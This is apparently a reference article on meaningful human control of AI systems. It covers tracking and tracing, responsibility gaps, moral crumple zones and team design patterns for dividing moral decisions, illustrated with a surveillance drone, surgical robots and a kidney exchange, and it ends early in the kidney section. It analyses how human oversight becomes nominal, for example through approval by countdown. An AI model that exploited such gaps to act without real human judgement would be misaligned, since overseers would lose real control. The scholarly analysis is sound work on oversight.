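# Meaningful human control and the allocation of moral decisions between humans and AI

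## Moral decisions, human control and the division of work with machines

Meaningful human control is a standard for machines that act with some independence. A machine meets it when its behavior responds to human moral reasons and an informed person can fairly be held responsible for what it does. The standard matters wherever people and AI systems share a task, because some decisions in the task can be morally right or wrong, and someone has to decide whether a person or the AI system makes them.

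Suppose the police send up a drone to look for a missing child, and its camera picks out a man who has crossed the same square three times in an hour. The software could match his face against a database, store his route and send an officer his profile, or it could leave him alone. A profile might help find the child, but it would also put a passer-by who has done nothing wrong into a police file. The officer at the screen could decide (direct human control), the software could follow a rule that a police chief approved in advance (indirect human control), or the software could decide without any human judgement. *Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* (Van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates such arrangements with drone surveillance and surgical robots.

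*Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) defines a moral decision as one that affects human values. Profiling the man is a moral decision by this definition. Physical integrity is the obvious value in the paper's military setting, but privacy, safety, freedom and equality count too. Doing nothing and passing the matter to someone else also count as decisions, so leaving the man alone is a moral decision, and so was the earlier decision to let the software choose. The effect on values may come later. For example, when software classifies a radar contact as hostile, a commander further down the chain may use force because of that label. The definition is very broad, since few decisions about people affect no values, and most of the difficulty lies in working out which decisions matter enough to need a human.

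A machine can also carry out a moral decision without making one. A guided torpedo that hits its target carries out a decision the crew made at launch. A naval mine that explodes when it detects a certain acoustic signature has a looser instruction, and an unmanned vessel with orders to neutralise whatever it classifies as a threat has a looser one still. Van Diggelen and colleagues see a spectrum with no clear boundary, so experts have to judge whether the machine has real freedom in interpreting its orders. An order to "find the person in this photograph" leaves the drone little freedom, while "report anyone suspicious" leaves it a lot.

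### How the phrase left the battlefield

The phrase "meaningful human control" developed in the debate over autonomous weapons. An early use is in Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), a policy paper from a British organisation that works to prevent harm from weapons. The British government had promised Parliament that weapons would always operate under human control. But a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note described letting an unmanned aircraft fire on its own sensor data, without asking a human, as a small technical step, and stated that this would be legal if the controlling system properly assessed the laws of war. Article 36 argued that promising only "human control" excludes very little, because a human sets the parameters of any weapon's mission. It called for meaningful control over each individual attack, with at least three requirements: adequate information about the target,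 the context and the likely effects; a positive action by a human operator to start the attack; and accountability for the outcome.

Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, reduced meaningful human control to two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that a person who presses "fire" because a computer indicates it, without understanding the situation, does not have substantive control. They deliberately left the rest open and treated the word "meaningful" mainly as a sign that the concept still needed a collective definition.

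Both premises apply outside war. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) argued that transport accidents, healthcare and the abuse of personal data can affect people's lives as much as military operations do. By 2021, when Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues published *Meaningful human control*, researchers had applied the concept to automated cars, truck convoys, surgical robots, medical diagnosis, smart homes and content moderation. That paper's second example, after the car, is a hiring system that scores video interviews by facial expression, choice of words and tone of voice. The employer sets a pass mark, and neither the employer nor the candidate learns how the software computed the score. A person can be as absent from that decision as from an automatic attack. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based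 Science* (2026) extends the idea to scientists who rely on machine learning for their results.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the most influential definition of meaningful human control. They started from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of responsibility. On that theory, a person is responsible for an action if the mental process behind it could respond to strong reasons for acting otherwise and was the person's own. An agoraphobic who sees someone in need of help in the street but cannot go out fails the first condition. A brainwashed person fails the second, because the reasons they act on belong to somebody else. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and they adapt both conditions to the people and the machine together.

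Tracking, their version of responding to reasons, requires the system to respond, demonstrably and verifiably, to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. They borrow the word from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, in which a belief has to follow the facts in hypothetical situations as well as the actual one. A sensor meant to establish whether children are present at a target, for example, would have to register them in any situation where they were there, and only then. A good record alone does not prove that it would. One image classifier learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies without fail, but it was responding to the snow behind the wolves and would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf. Besides following the facts, the system must follow the relevant humans' moral reasons, so that its behaviour would change if those reasons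 changed.

The definition does not specify whose reasons count. They may be those of the operator, designers, legislators or policy-makers, so *Human-controllable AI* (2025) describes tracking as control that is often indirect and runs through a chain of people. The reasons also do not have to be good. If a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage, the weapon is still under meaningful human control on this account, and the commander is clearly to blame for a deliberate, unlawful attack.

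Tracing requires that at least one person who designs, programs, operates or deploys the system is in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also understand that others may rightly hold them to account for those effects. The idea comes from cases such as drunk driving. A drunk driver cannot control the car at the moment of the crash, but their responsibility traces back to the choice to drink when they knew they would be driving. Similarly, a pilot has a duty to check before take-off that the automatic systems on board will allow them to fulfil their duties, and the designers have a duty to make that check possible.

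A system can meet one of the two conditions without meeting the other. If the police drone's software, like the wolf classifier, has learned to respond to the background, and flags people as suspicious because of poor street lighting, tracking fails. Tracing still holds if the engineer who approved the software had the test images, the skill to interpret them and a clear understanding that she would answer for mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a case in which tracing fails. The programmers of a weapon know its limits but feel no responsibility for its use, because they assume that commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate the weapon, because nobody trained them properly. Even if this weapon responded to all the right reasons, no single person would both understand it and feel responsible for its use.

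Philosophers disagree about which condition determines who is responsible. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, disputes that tracking has a role in assigning responsibility, which would leave only tracing. The drone case supports this view, since it seems fair to blame the engineer even though the software tracked nothing of moral relevance. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven consider both conditions necessary for control. They also argue that tracing should ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent the harm, not just identify a culprit after an accident. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) focuses even less on blame and describes the task as closing a "control gap" by building systems whose level of risk is morally acceptable. Tracing may well be enough to identify someone who can fairly answer for the drone, but control must involve more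 than tracing, because tracing does not help the man who ends up in a police file because he stood under a broken lamp.

Both conditions face a separate difficulty when the moral reasons do not single out one best action. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (2025) deals with such cases. One may arise when protecting a stranger's privacy would slightly reduce the chance of finding a child. A designer who wants the drone to track the relevant reasons then has no single correct answer to build in, and there is no agreed standard for judging the person who should answer for the result.

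### Where the human stands, and when

Engineers and lawyers often describe control by the human's position. A person *in the loop* must take part before the system acts, a person *on the loop* watches and can override it, and a person *off the loop* cannot intervene once the system is running. These terms don't describe the quality of the control. *Epistemic Control* points out that someone can be in the loop without being able to influence the system or understand it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that even a person far away in space and time can be in control, provided that the system tracks the right reasons and someone meets the tracing condition.

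Van Diggelen and colleagues also distinguish types of control by when people decide. With *prior control*, people decide before the moral problem arises, as when a police chief writes the rule on whom a drone may profile. With *real-time control*, they decide while the problem is happening, as when an officer takes over the camera. Prior control leaves time to deliberate, consult a lawyer or ask the residents, but the people writing the rule cannot know the details of each case. People deciding in real time know the context but often lack the time to deliberate. Van Diggelen and colleagues recommend making moral decisions as early as possible and keeping real-time control for late adjustments. This is sensible where planners can foresee the problem, but less helpful where the system is useful precisely because nobody can foresee the problems it will face.

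When a human's position and real influence differ, one result is a responsibility gap, a harm for which no human can fairly be held responsible. The philosopher Andreas Matthias described this gap in 2004, writing that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to assume responsibility for them (quoted in *The Start Button Problem*, 2025). *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) reports that Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci later distinguished four kinds of gap. In a culpability gap, nobody deserves the blame. In gaps of moral and of public accountability, nobody can explain why the system acted as it did. In an active responsibility gap, nobody is in a position to prevent the harm. The programmers and the overconfident commanders create a gap of this last kind before anyone fires a shot. *The Start Button Problem* finds that no proposed remedy, including maintaining human control,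 has won consensus.

The other failure is the *moral crumple zone*, in which someone, usually the operator closest to the machine, takes the blame for a failure of the wider system. Van Diggelen and colleagues give the example of an autonomous car that meets a difficult situation on the motorway and suddenly transfers full control to the driver. The driver has neither the time nor the awareness to act and becomes a scapegoat for bad design. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes the same pattern in software work, where people who lacked the authority, information or time to stop an action are blamed because they were close to the event, even though they didn't control it. Nominal control, in which a human formally approves decisions but lacks the time, information or authority to change them, makes this more likely. An organisation that adds a human approver to close a responsibility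 gap may create a crumple zone instead.

### Four properties a designer can build

Tracking and tracing give designers a goal but little guidance on how to reach it, so Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose four properties that a system of people and AI should have.

The system should have an explicit *moral operational design domain* and stay within it. Car engineers use "operational design domain" for the roads, weather and traffic in which an automated driving system can function; outside that domain the human driver is responsible. The moral version adds the conditions in which it is morally acceptable for the system to operate. A hammer can serve as a weapon, but in most circumstances nobody ought to use it as one. For the hiring software, the relevant moral reasons might include reducing discrimination, which the employer wants, and candidates' freedom to decide how they present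 themselves. Such reasons can conflict and people disagree about them, so the domain's boundaries will be imprecise. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues conclude that humans, not the AI, must decide when the system should leave its domain. Humans must also be free to decide that AI has no acceptable use in a given context.

People and AI systems should also have compatible representations of the task, their roles and each other's limits. If a driver believes the car is in control while the car's software treats the driver as in control, nobody steers. In hiring, people and the AI system need a shared definition of "teamwork" or "creativity" for the particular job before scores for these qualities can be meaningful.

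Then there is a rule about how much responsibility a person can bear, which Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues take from earlier work on human-machine systems. In short form it is

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability.

People should answer only for what they have the authority to control, and they should have authority only over what they are able to do. Ability includes skill, tools and time. A driver warned at the last second still has formal authority over the car but doesn't have enough time to act. A manager who signs off the software's hiring list without assessing the candidates has authority but does not exercise it. The moral crumple zone breaks this rule because operators are held responsible for more than they were able to do.

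Finally, explicit links should connect what the AI does to the decisions of people who know that they are responsible. Forward links ensure that anyone who makes a morally significant choice about the system's design or use knows it at the time. Backward links let an investigator trace a harm back to the human decisions that led to it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues concede that this may be stricter than the original tracing condition, which requires only that a suitable person exist. They defend the stricter version because otherwise nobody could check whether the condition holds.

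Engineers, designers, computer scientists and philosophers arrived at the four properties through structured discussion, not trials of working systems, so their claim that each property is necessary rests on argument. They do not claim that the four are sufficient. Each property comes in degrees, and how much is enough remains open. Interviews offer a partial check. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* cites a study that applied tracking and tracing in interviews with 103 users of Tesla's driver-assistance features, and suggests similar questions for teams whose AI agents prepare changes to live software. If team members give different answers about when a human has to approve a change, they do not share an understanding of who is responsible.

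### What the control is for

How much human control is enough, and who should have it, also depends on what the control is for. People ask for human control for at least five reasons, which lead to different arrangements for the drone.

If the purpose of human control is safety and precision, a human should be involved wherever measurement shows that this reduces errors. If police software wrongly profiles fewer people by itself than with an officer's help, there is no safety reason to involve the officer in the decision. If the purpose is responsibility, the police need a clearly designated person, who may work far from the screen, perhaps as head of the unit that bought the drone. Accountability sometimes requires only that someone can find out why the system chose one course over another, and a technical tool for explaining its output may make this possible.

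Concern for morality and dignity again favors giving control to the officer. Those who hold that a machine should not decide certain things about a person want a human to make the choice itself, and when the decision is lethal, they want a human to take the last step before a death, however accurate the machine is. Democratic engagement and consent would move some of the control outside the police, to the residents who live under the drone and to the man in the square, who would need enough insight into the system to challenge his profile. The last purpose is the stability of institutions. A company may keep a person behind the wheel of an automated car because pedestrians trust the car more that way, even if the crash figures stay the same. Since the appearance of control can be enough for this purpose, it is the only one that nominal control might serve, at least until the public finds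 out.

A city could want several of these purposes at once and find that they conflict. If the software does better in tests but dignity is a reason to have the officer decide, the tracking and tracing conditions do not settle the choice, because either arrangement might satisfy both. The city has to rank the purposes, which is itself a moral decision.

### Why ability does not settle the matter

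Engineers divided work between people and machines long before they asked who should make moral decisions, and they mostly assigned each task to whichever did it better. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues produced the classic list of these abilities in 1951, in a report on air traffic control. They considered people better at improvising, recognising patterns and exercising judgement, and machines better at speed, repetition and calculation. Designers later allowed the assignment to change during the work, which is called dynamic task allocation.

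This method does not settle who should answer for a moral decision. The British doctrine note of 2011 treated proportionality, the rule that civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage, as a problem that was difficult for a machine to solve. On that view, a better machine would be entitled to solve it. Article 36 objected that the rule sets no threshold for a calculation to reach, and that it requires a moral judgement from someone who is free to break the law and chooses to comply. Even if not every moral decision is like this, who would make it best and who should answer for it are separate questions. Van der Waa, Verdult and colleagues (2021) make the legal argument in *Moral Decision Making in Human-Agent Teams* that artificial agents have no legal position, so humans have to be accountable, and for that they need control. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues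 likewise allow that an AI can have ability and authority, but reserve responsibility for humans.

A human who lacks the time or information to decide well should not be given the decision, whatever the reason for wanting a human to make it, because that person becomes a "moral crumple zone", blamed for failures they had little power to prevent. Someone who wants human control only for safety will give each decision to whichever of the two, human or machine, makes it better. For those who want human control for other reasons, a machine's greater accuracy is a reason to use its advice but is not enough to justify letting it choose.

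A designer therefore needs to record more than whether people or machines are better at each task. Van Tuijn et al. describe *team design patterns* as an expansion of traditional models of task allocation. These patterns are reusable diagrams that show how a team of people and machines divides roles, responsibilities and coordination. For the drone, such a diagram would have to show who or what detects that the man in the square raises a moral question, and how the decision then reaches the person or machine that makes it.

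## Four ways to divide moral decisions: a surgical robot and a surveillance drone

*Allocation of moral decision-making in human-agent teams* contains four such diagrams, ranging from one in which a human makes every moral decision to one in which a machine does. Van der Waa and colleagues published them in 2020 as illustrations, without testing them, and applied them to two scenarios. In one, a drone watches public spaces, searching an area, profiling people who behave suspiciously or match a description, and warning them. A mistake may be minor, such as filming a passer-by or missing a shoplifter, or serious, such as using force to warn an innocent person or failing to stop a terrorist attack.

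In the other scenario, a robot operates on patients. During brain surgery, a critical step may risk brain damage, but abandoning the operation would greatly shorten the patient's life. Whoever chooses also has to respect what the patient decided beforehand. Some decisions are also more urgent than others, since stopping a bleed can't wait for a discussion the way disinfecting a wound can. In 2020 surgeons still controlled such robots remotely at every step, so the scenario concerns more independent robots.

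### The parts of moral work

Van der Waa and colleagues divide a team's work into direct and indirect work. Direct work brings the team closer to its goal, and includes sensing, acting and making decisions, including moral ones. Indirect work makes the team better at reaching the goal without bringing it any closer. Examples are being on standby, monitoring a machine in case it needs help, and handovers, in which one team member tells another about the task's progress, threats and circumstances.

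Some indirect work is specifically moral. *Moral supervision* means watching a task to notice when a moral decision arises. The supervisor has to recognise the situation, identify the values it affects and decide whether they matter enough to call for a moral decision. *Value elicitation* means asking people for their moral values so that a machine can apply them. A team can ask once, at intervals or continuously. *Explaining the moral context* means telling whoever joins the decision what is at stake.

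Moral supervision is more powerful than it sounds, because the supervisor also filters what gets reported. If a drone's software classifies a profile as too trivial to report, it has decided the matter before any officer hears of it.

The diagrams use four kinds of agent. The human can notice and make moral decisions, an ability that Van der Waa and colleagues assumed without examining. The ordinary artificial agent has no moral competence, which was true of most AI systems in 2020. A partial artificial moral agent can support a human but cannot handle moral decisions entirely alone. For instance, it may be able to notice a moral decision but not make it. A full artificial moral agent makes moral decisions independently, at least as well as a human. Van der Waa and colleagues doubted that anyone could build one soon, if ever, and this is their main reason for treating moral decisions as teamwork.

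### The human moral decision maker

In the simplest pattern, an ordinary artificial agent does the main task while a human monitors both the task and its moral aspects. When the human sees a moral decision coming, they stop the agent and make the decision themselves. The human has to foresee the decision in time and understand what is at stake. The agent needs no moral competence, but it has to be able to stop and resume at any moment.

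The drone suits this pattern fairly well, because it spends most of its time searching, and it profiles or warns people less often. Officers follow the video and the drone's intended next steps, and intervene before it profiles or warns anyone. For surgery, the paper says only that similar issues would arise. A surgeon would have to follow the whole operation, recognise that the robot's next step could damage the brain, and stop the arm before it moved. Being able to stop at any moment is also a harder requirement in surgery, because halting halfway through a cut may harm the patient, whereas a drone can hover.

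The pattern fails when the human has too much to watch. An invented example shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose one police officer supervises several drones, and checking each drone's video takes her 5 seconds a minute. On average, each drone finds someone to profile once every 20 minutes, and she needs 60 seconds to judge the case. That adds an average of 3 seconds a minute, so each drone takes up 8 seconds of every minute. With *n* drones,

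share of her time in use = 8*n* / 60.

Four drones take up 32 seconds of her time each minute, seven take up 56, and eight would take up 64, which is more than she has. With ten drones she has 80 seconds of work for every 60 seconds, so a quarter of it goes undone. If she misses moral decisions as often as she misses everything else, the drones make seven or eight of the 30 profiling decisions each hour without her. Problems start well before ten drones, because she cannot watch the others while she is judging a case. With seven drones, the chance that at least one of the other six reaches a profiling decision during that minute is about one in four (1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 0.26).

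Van der Waa and colleagues see it as an advantage that the human is responsible for every moral decision, whether made or missed. But the officer with ten drones would then be responsible for seven or eight decisions an hour that she never saw, which breaks the rule that responsibility should not exceed ability. The researchers warn that the human may become an "ethical scapegoat" if designers apply the pattern wrongly, which is easy to do because the pattern sets no limit on the number of machines per person. Too little work is also a danger, because a bored or drowsy supervisor misses decisions too.

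### Supported moral decision-making

One way to reduce the human's workload is to have them watch only for moral decisions instead of the whole task. They would then know less about the situation when a moral decision arises, so the machine would have to explain it. To do this, the machine must be a partial artificial moral agent, with enough knowledge of morality to work out which facts matter.

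In the paper's example, a complication during an operation threatens the patient's welfare, and a doctor interrupts the robot and is about to treat it. The robot's software detects that the treatment could reduce the patient's quality of life enough to conflict with a decision the patient communicated earlier. It reminds the doctor of that decision and explains how the available options would affect quality of life. The doctor, who might otherwise have acted on instinct, can then weigh the patient's welfare against the patient's wishes.

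This example doesn't quite fit the pattern it illustrates, in which the human is supposed to notice the moral decision. The doctor interrupted because of a medical complication, and the robot identified the moral conflict. Without the robot's explanation, the doctor might have made a moral decision without knowing it.

With the drone, the officer might stop the software just before it profiles the man who keeps crossing the square. The software would report how often he has crossed, how closely he matches a suspect's description and what the profile would record. If it left out the bus stop where he has been waiting, she might approve a profile she would otherwise have refused. Van der Waa and colleagues recognise that an explanation can unintentionally bias the human, and they expect a responsibility gap to follow because it becomes unclear whether the choice was really the human's.

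The reduction in effort is also uncertain. If watching only for moral decisions takes the invented officer 3 seconds per drone instead of 5, each drone takes up 6 seconds of each minute and she can manage ten at most. But she may have to follow the task closely to see what is morally at stake. The paper concedes that moral supervision alone could be as tiring as both kinds together, in which case her limit would again be seven drones.

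### Coactive moral decision-making

In the coactive pattern, the human is on standby rather than watching, and may be doing unrelated work. A partial artificial moral agent does the task and looks out for moral decisions. When it finds one, it calls the human, hands over the work and explains the moral context, and the two decide together. The agent might exclude options that violate its model of morality, or suggest options that resemble past decisions with good results.

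A drone would pick out the people it might profile or warn, send the officer an overview and contribute to the decision. A surgical robot would operate by itself until a choice could affect the patient's life, or quality of life, in an unexpected way. It would then connect the surgeon by remote control and provide information and reasoning. It might also restrict the surgeon's options. If it can do that, it is doubtful that the human still makes the moral decisions, which Van der Waa and colleagues list as an advantage. The pattern doesn't specify whether the surgeon can override the restriction, and that determines who makes the final decision.

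The human also depends on the machine to select the cases, the facts and often the options, so according to the paper, this pattern is likely to widen the responsibility gap. The human cannot intervene until the machine calls on them, and nobody else is watching for moral decisions that the machine fails to recognise.

A handover also takes time. In the invented example, suppose the officer needs 30 seconds to catch up before she spends her usual 60 seconds judging the case. Each drone then takes up an average of 4.5 seconds of her time per minute, so 13 drones would leave her almost no time for the unrelated work that the pattern is meant to allow. The delay also gives the man in the square an extra half-minute to walk away, and it may be too long for a patient who is bleeding. Van der Waa and colleagues acknowledge that the handover may take too long for a timely decision, but they do not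 specify what the robot should do while it waits.

### Autonomous moral decision-making

In the last pattern, the human is free once they have supplied their values. A full artificial moral agent incorporates those values in its decision model, does the task, and identifies and makes the moral decisions. This works only if people can express their values adequately, the model represents those values faithfully, and the machine recognises moral decisions in time and understands their implications. The team elicits the values again after a single decision or a longer period, in case the first attempt was inadequate or people's values have changed.

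The drone would fly with values collected beforehand, and no officer would take part until the next round of elicitation. In surgery, a doctor would answer questions about values, switch the robot on and leave the rest to it. The paper assigns elicitation to "the human", but its surgical scenario involves at least two people, the surgeon and the patient. Surgeons differ in their values and practices, and the patient has a right to decide about their own treatment. If the robot learns only the surgeon's values, it may go ahead with an operation that the patient would have stopped.

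The advantage is that people can trace every decision back to a controlled elicitation process. This traceability is weaker than the tracing condition, which requires someone who understands what the system may do. A doctor who answered a set of questions months ago may not have known how the robot would apply the answers to a particular complication.

In 2020 van der Waa and colleagues considered this pattern impossible to implement effectively. They also feared that nobody would find an adequate way to elicit human values or know when to repeat the process. Researchers have tried several ways to elicit values, including asking people to choose between hypothetical cases, and the choice of kidney recipients is a test case for these methods. Van Diggelen and colleagues have since worked out patterns of prior control for military missions.

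### From patterns to policies

Van der Waa and colleagues suggest that patterns could help to organise policy debates. They distinguish patterns that allow meaningful human control directly (the human decision maker and supported patterns), those that allow it indirectly (the coactive and autonomous patterns), and those that prevent it. They give this distinction only a sentence and add that the patterns do not define legal responsibility. The distinction is worth keeping, but it will be difficult to use in writing a policy.

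The word "direct" is one source of confusion, because direct control is unrelated to direct work. In the autonomous pattern, the machine does all the direct work and humans control it indirectly. A supervisor in the human decision maker pattern has direct control, even while doing indirect work for most of the shift.

The coactive pattern counts as indirect control, although a human helps to make each decision. The label makes sense if it describes how the human becomes involved. The surgeon can act only when the robot calls her, so she has no control if the robot misses the problem. But "indirect" then covers both a surgeon who examines the patient's situation before deciding and one who recorded her values months earlier and is at home when the robot decides. A hospital that required "at least indirect control" would accept either.

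"Prevent" is the least clear of the three. None of the four patterns is an example, since even the autonomous one applies values people supplied. A clearer example would be a drone that profiles people using criteria its own software developed and nobody has reviewed or approved. Saying that this drone prevents human control describes how it works, not whether a policy permits or forbids it.

### Three questions for reading a policy

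Because the labels hide these differences, this reference uses three questions of its own to read any policy. Who notices the moral decision? Who makes it? When does a human exercise judgement? The four patterns, and a system without human control, give these answers:

| Arrangement | Who notices? | Who decides? | When does a human exercise judgement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human moral decision maker | Human | Human | When the decision arises |
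| Supported | Human, sometimes with the machine's help | Human, after the machine explains | When the decision arises |
| Coactive | Machine | Human and machine together | After the machine calls |
| Autonomous | Machine | Machine, using values people supplied | Beforehand, and at each new elicitation |
| No human control | Machine, or nobody | Machine | Never |

The questions also help in drafting. The following clauses are invented examples for a police drone. A clause that requires direct control could read:

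> An officer must watch the drone's video throughout the flight. The drone must not profile or warn anyone until that officer has judged the case. No officer may watch more than four drones at once.

The limit of four drones matters as much as the rest. Without it, the police could technically comply by giving one officer ten drones, and much of her control would be nominal. In the invented example, four drones would take up just over half of the officer's time, but a real police force would have to measure how many its officers can manage.

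A clause that allows indirect control could read:

> The drone may search without an officer watching. Before it profiles or warns anyone, it must either call the duty officer and wait for a decision, or apply rules that the police board has approved within the past six months. If the officer does not answer within 60 seconds, the drone must leave the person alone.

This clause names both forms of indirect control, so a reader can see that an officer will judge some people's cases but not others. The last sentence also contains a moral decision, because the board has decided in advance to protect the person's privacy when no officer answers, even if that person turns out to be dangerous.

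For a system that no human controls, the clause could read:

> The drone may profile people by criteria that its software has developed, without an officer's decision or an approved rule.

Replacing "may" with "must not" turns this permission into a ban, but the police could still choose between direct and indirect control. A policy that only forbids the absence of control therefore does little to settle who decides. The people who wrote the permission used their judgement when they let the software choose, and they should answer for that. One could argue that every policy therefore involves some human control, but these people had no influence on whom the software would choose or for what reasons, so their judgement did not shape the moral decision about the man in the square.

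### Allocating decisions by risk

A policy must also set the kind of control each decision gets. *Human-controllable AI*, a December 2025 book chapter, proposes allocating decisions by risk. AI may decide alone in low-risk, routine work such as data entry and basic customer support. For moderate-risk work, such as shopping suggestions and content moderation, AI may propose decisions but humans must supervise. For high-risk uses, including surgical robots and autonomous weapons, AI may only support humans, who make the final decision.

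This gives organisations a simple rule and directs scarce human attention to where mistakes do the most harm. The rule would exclude the autonomous pattern from surgery, and probably the coactive pattern too, in which the robot operates alone until it finds a moral problem.

But people have to agree on the level of risk. *Responsible AI Made Easy for Organisations* (2020), a guide from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), also matches human involvement to the severity and probability of harm. In its example of a system that recommends products, a bad recommendation is no serious problem because the customer can decline it, so a company could consider leaving humans out of the loop. *Human-controllable AI* follows the same principle but puts shopping suggestions at moderate risk and makes human supervision mandatory.

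Severity and probability may also be too few factors. PDPC's *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, January 2020) allows organisations to consider the nature of the harm, whether it is reversible and whether human involvement is feasible. Reversibility helps to separate the two scenarios, since the police can delete a mistaken profile if they discover the mistake, while nobody can undo brain damage. Human involvement may not be feasible even when the danger is great, because a bleed may be too fast for a handover. Singapore's January 2026 framework for AI agents, summarised in Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* (2026), combines risk assessment and limits on agents' powers with human accountability "at critical points", though someone or something still has to recognise those points when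 they come.

A rule based on risk can miss what a moral supervisor is supposed to catch. *Human-controllable AI* recommends that a system hand control to a human when it detects an abnormal situation, such as missing data or low confidence. But the surgical robot in the supported pattern might have complete data and high confidence in how to treat the complication. The moral problem is that the patient did not want the result, and a robot that handed over control only when its confidence was low would have gone ahead anyway.

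Under the chapter's oversight rules, high-risk systems get real-time oversight, medium-risk systems get regular review, and low-risk systems only need records that allow people to trace what happened. But the chapter also warns that people who watch a reliable system for a long time lose attention and trust it too much, so the most dangerous decisions would depend on monitoring that people do badly. The chapter also leaves unclear when people should judge medium-risk decisions. Supervising a proposal could mean judging it before it takes effect, but a regular review may come weeks afterwards.

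A single task can involve decisions with very different risks, as when the drone moves from searching to profiling to warning. In *Designing by Degree*, van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2026) adapt the pattern language to this by letting authority vary from one action to the next. They developed their patterns for a fleet of uncrewed naval boats. In the mixed version, the system gathers and interprets information, ranks possible actions and gives reasons. It carries out routine manoeuvres on its own, such as keeping the boats apart, and asks for human approval before any action that is critical to safety or could escalate a conflict. Organisations can lock critical actions before the mission so that nobody can switch them to automatic.

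This fits the drone better than one level of risk for the whole flight, but "approval" here can include silence. In the version that van Tuijn and colleagues describe, the system goes ahead once the human approves or a visible countdown runs out. They class this as human-approved execution and place the human "in the loop", even though the human may have been busy with another boat. An officer who missed the countdown would appear to have approved a profile that she never saw. Under the sample clause for indirect control, by contrast, the drone stops if she does not respond. Two experts in naval operations assessed the original patterns and two more assessed the mixed one. The experts preferred different levels of automation for different stages of a decision, but van Tuijn and colleagues say that their claims for the mixed pattern still need a full evaluation.

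### Who notices, in later patterns

Researchers who extended the pattern language have described more precisely how to notice moral decisions. *Team Design Patterns for Moral Decisions in Hybrid Intelligent Systems* (van Stijn, Neerincx and colleagues, 2021) reworks the human decision maker and coactive patterns for a system that supports diabetes care. The system's predictions may be less accurate for patients from some ethnic groups, and correcting this usually lowers the average accuracy across all patients. How much accuracy to give up for fairness is a moral decision.

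In the human decision maker version, a developer monitors accuracy and fairness and changes the model when the balance is wrong. According to Van Stijn and colleagues, the developer needs, among other things, enough working memory to supervise both and enough medical and moral knowledge to decide. In the coactive version, the machine compares its own accuracy across groups and alerts the developer when the difference exceeds a limit people set in advance. In a more detailed variant, it might alert the developer when diagnoses are over 10% less accurate for one ethnic group.

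With a preset limit, the machine detects the difference, but people decided in advance what would count as a moral problem, so they exercise judgement both before and during the work. A preset limit is also easier to build and check than a general ability to recognise moral situations, but the machine misses whatever the limit does not cover. For example, if the system is accurate for women overall and for an ethnic minority overall but not for women from that minority, checking each group separately may not reveal the problem.

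Similar arrangements appear in designs that did not start from moral decisions. *Developing Team Design Patterns for Hybrid Intelligence Systems* (van Zoelen, Mioch and colleagues, 2023) describes a workshop where four groups of about six people designed teams for concrete uses and then looked for patterns that might apply elsewhere. One group imagined a factory fire in which a ground robot finds a victim, analyses the person's condition and determines whether it can handle the situation or needs a human. If it needs one, it sends the information to a first responder, who takes over. This design has much the same structure as the coactive pattern and the same weakness, because a robot that overestimates its ability to help will not call anyone.

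A scheme for dividing moral decisions can also leave out who is supposed to notice the moral problem. In *Team Design Patterns for Meaningful Human Control in Responsible Military Artificial Intelligence*, Van Diggelen, Boshuijzen-van Burken and Abbass (2025) sort control by what people control, when they control it and who does so, with three options for each and 27 possible combinations. Two of these dimensions correspond roughly to the questions about who decides and when. The third separates control over a machine's exact actions from control over its goals or over joint work with humans, a distinction that the three questions of this reference do not capture. But their scheme has no separate dimension for who notices. It treats awareness of the situation as a requirement for human control, so a designer could fill in all three dimensions without deciding whether the officer or the drone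 should spot the moral problem. They also warn that less direct forms of control make it easier for the person in control to evade responsibility. For example, an officer who relies on the drone to call can blame it for not calling, but an officer who was watching has less of an excuse for doing nothing.

These papers offer little evidence that any of the patterns leads to better moral decisions. Van Stijn and colleagues asked 30 researchers and developers at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, to rate theirs, and 20 replied. Most found the patterns understandable, coherent and applicable to other problems. The most common rating for effectiveness was neutral, and respondents explained that they could not judge it before anyone had built the system. They were also rating diagrams, which cannot show whether a tired supervisor will notice the decision in time. Researchers can only find that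 out by having people work under different patterns. Van den Bosch, Van Diggelen and colleagues (2025) did this with hospital triage in a simulated pandemic in *Measuring meaningful human control in human–AI teaming*.

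## Values collected in advance: choosing kidney recipients

In the autonomous pattern, people state their values beforehand and a machine decides each case. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, built a system of this kind that helps decide which patients receive a kidney, and tested it in simulation. The stakes are high, but the machine makes only one narrow kind of choice, so this is a favourable case for control through values collected in advance.

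### How a kidney exchange works

Many patients who need a kidney know someone who is willing to donate one but is medically incompatible with them. A kidney exchange lets such pairs trade donors. In the simplest trade, the donor in each of two pairs gives a kidney to the patient in the other. More pairs can take part, but exchanges typically limit a trade to two, three or four pairs because all the operations have to happen at once. Otherwise a donor could back out after their own patient had received a kidney.

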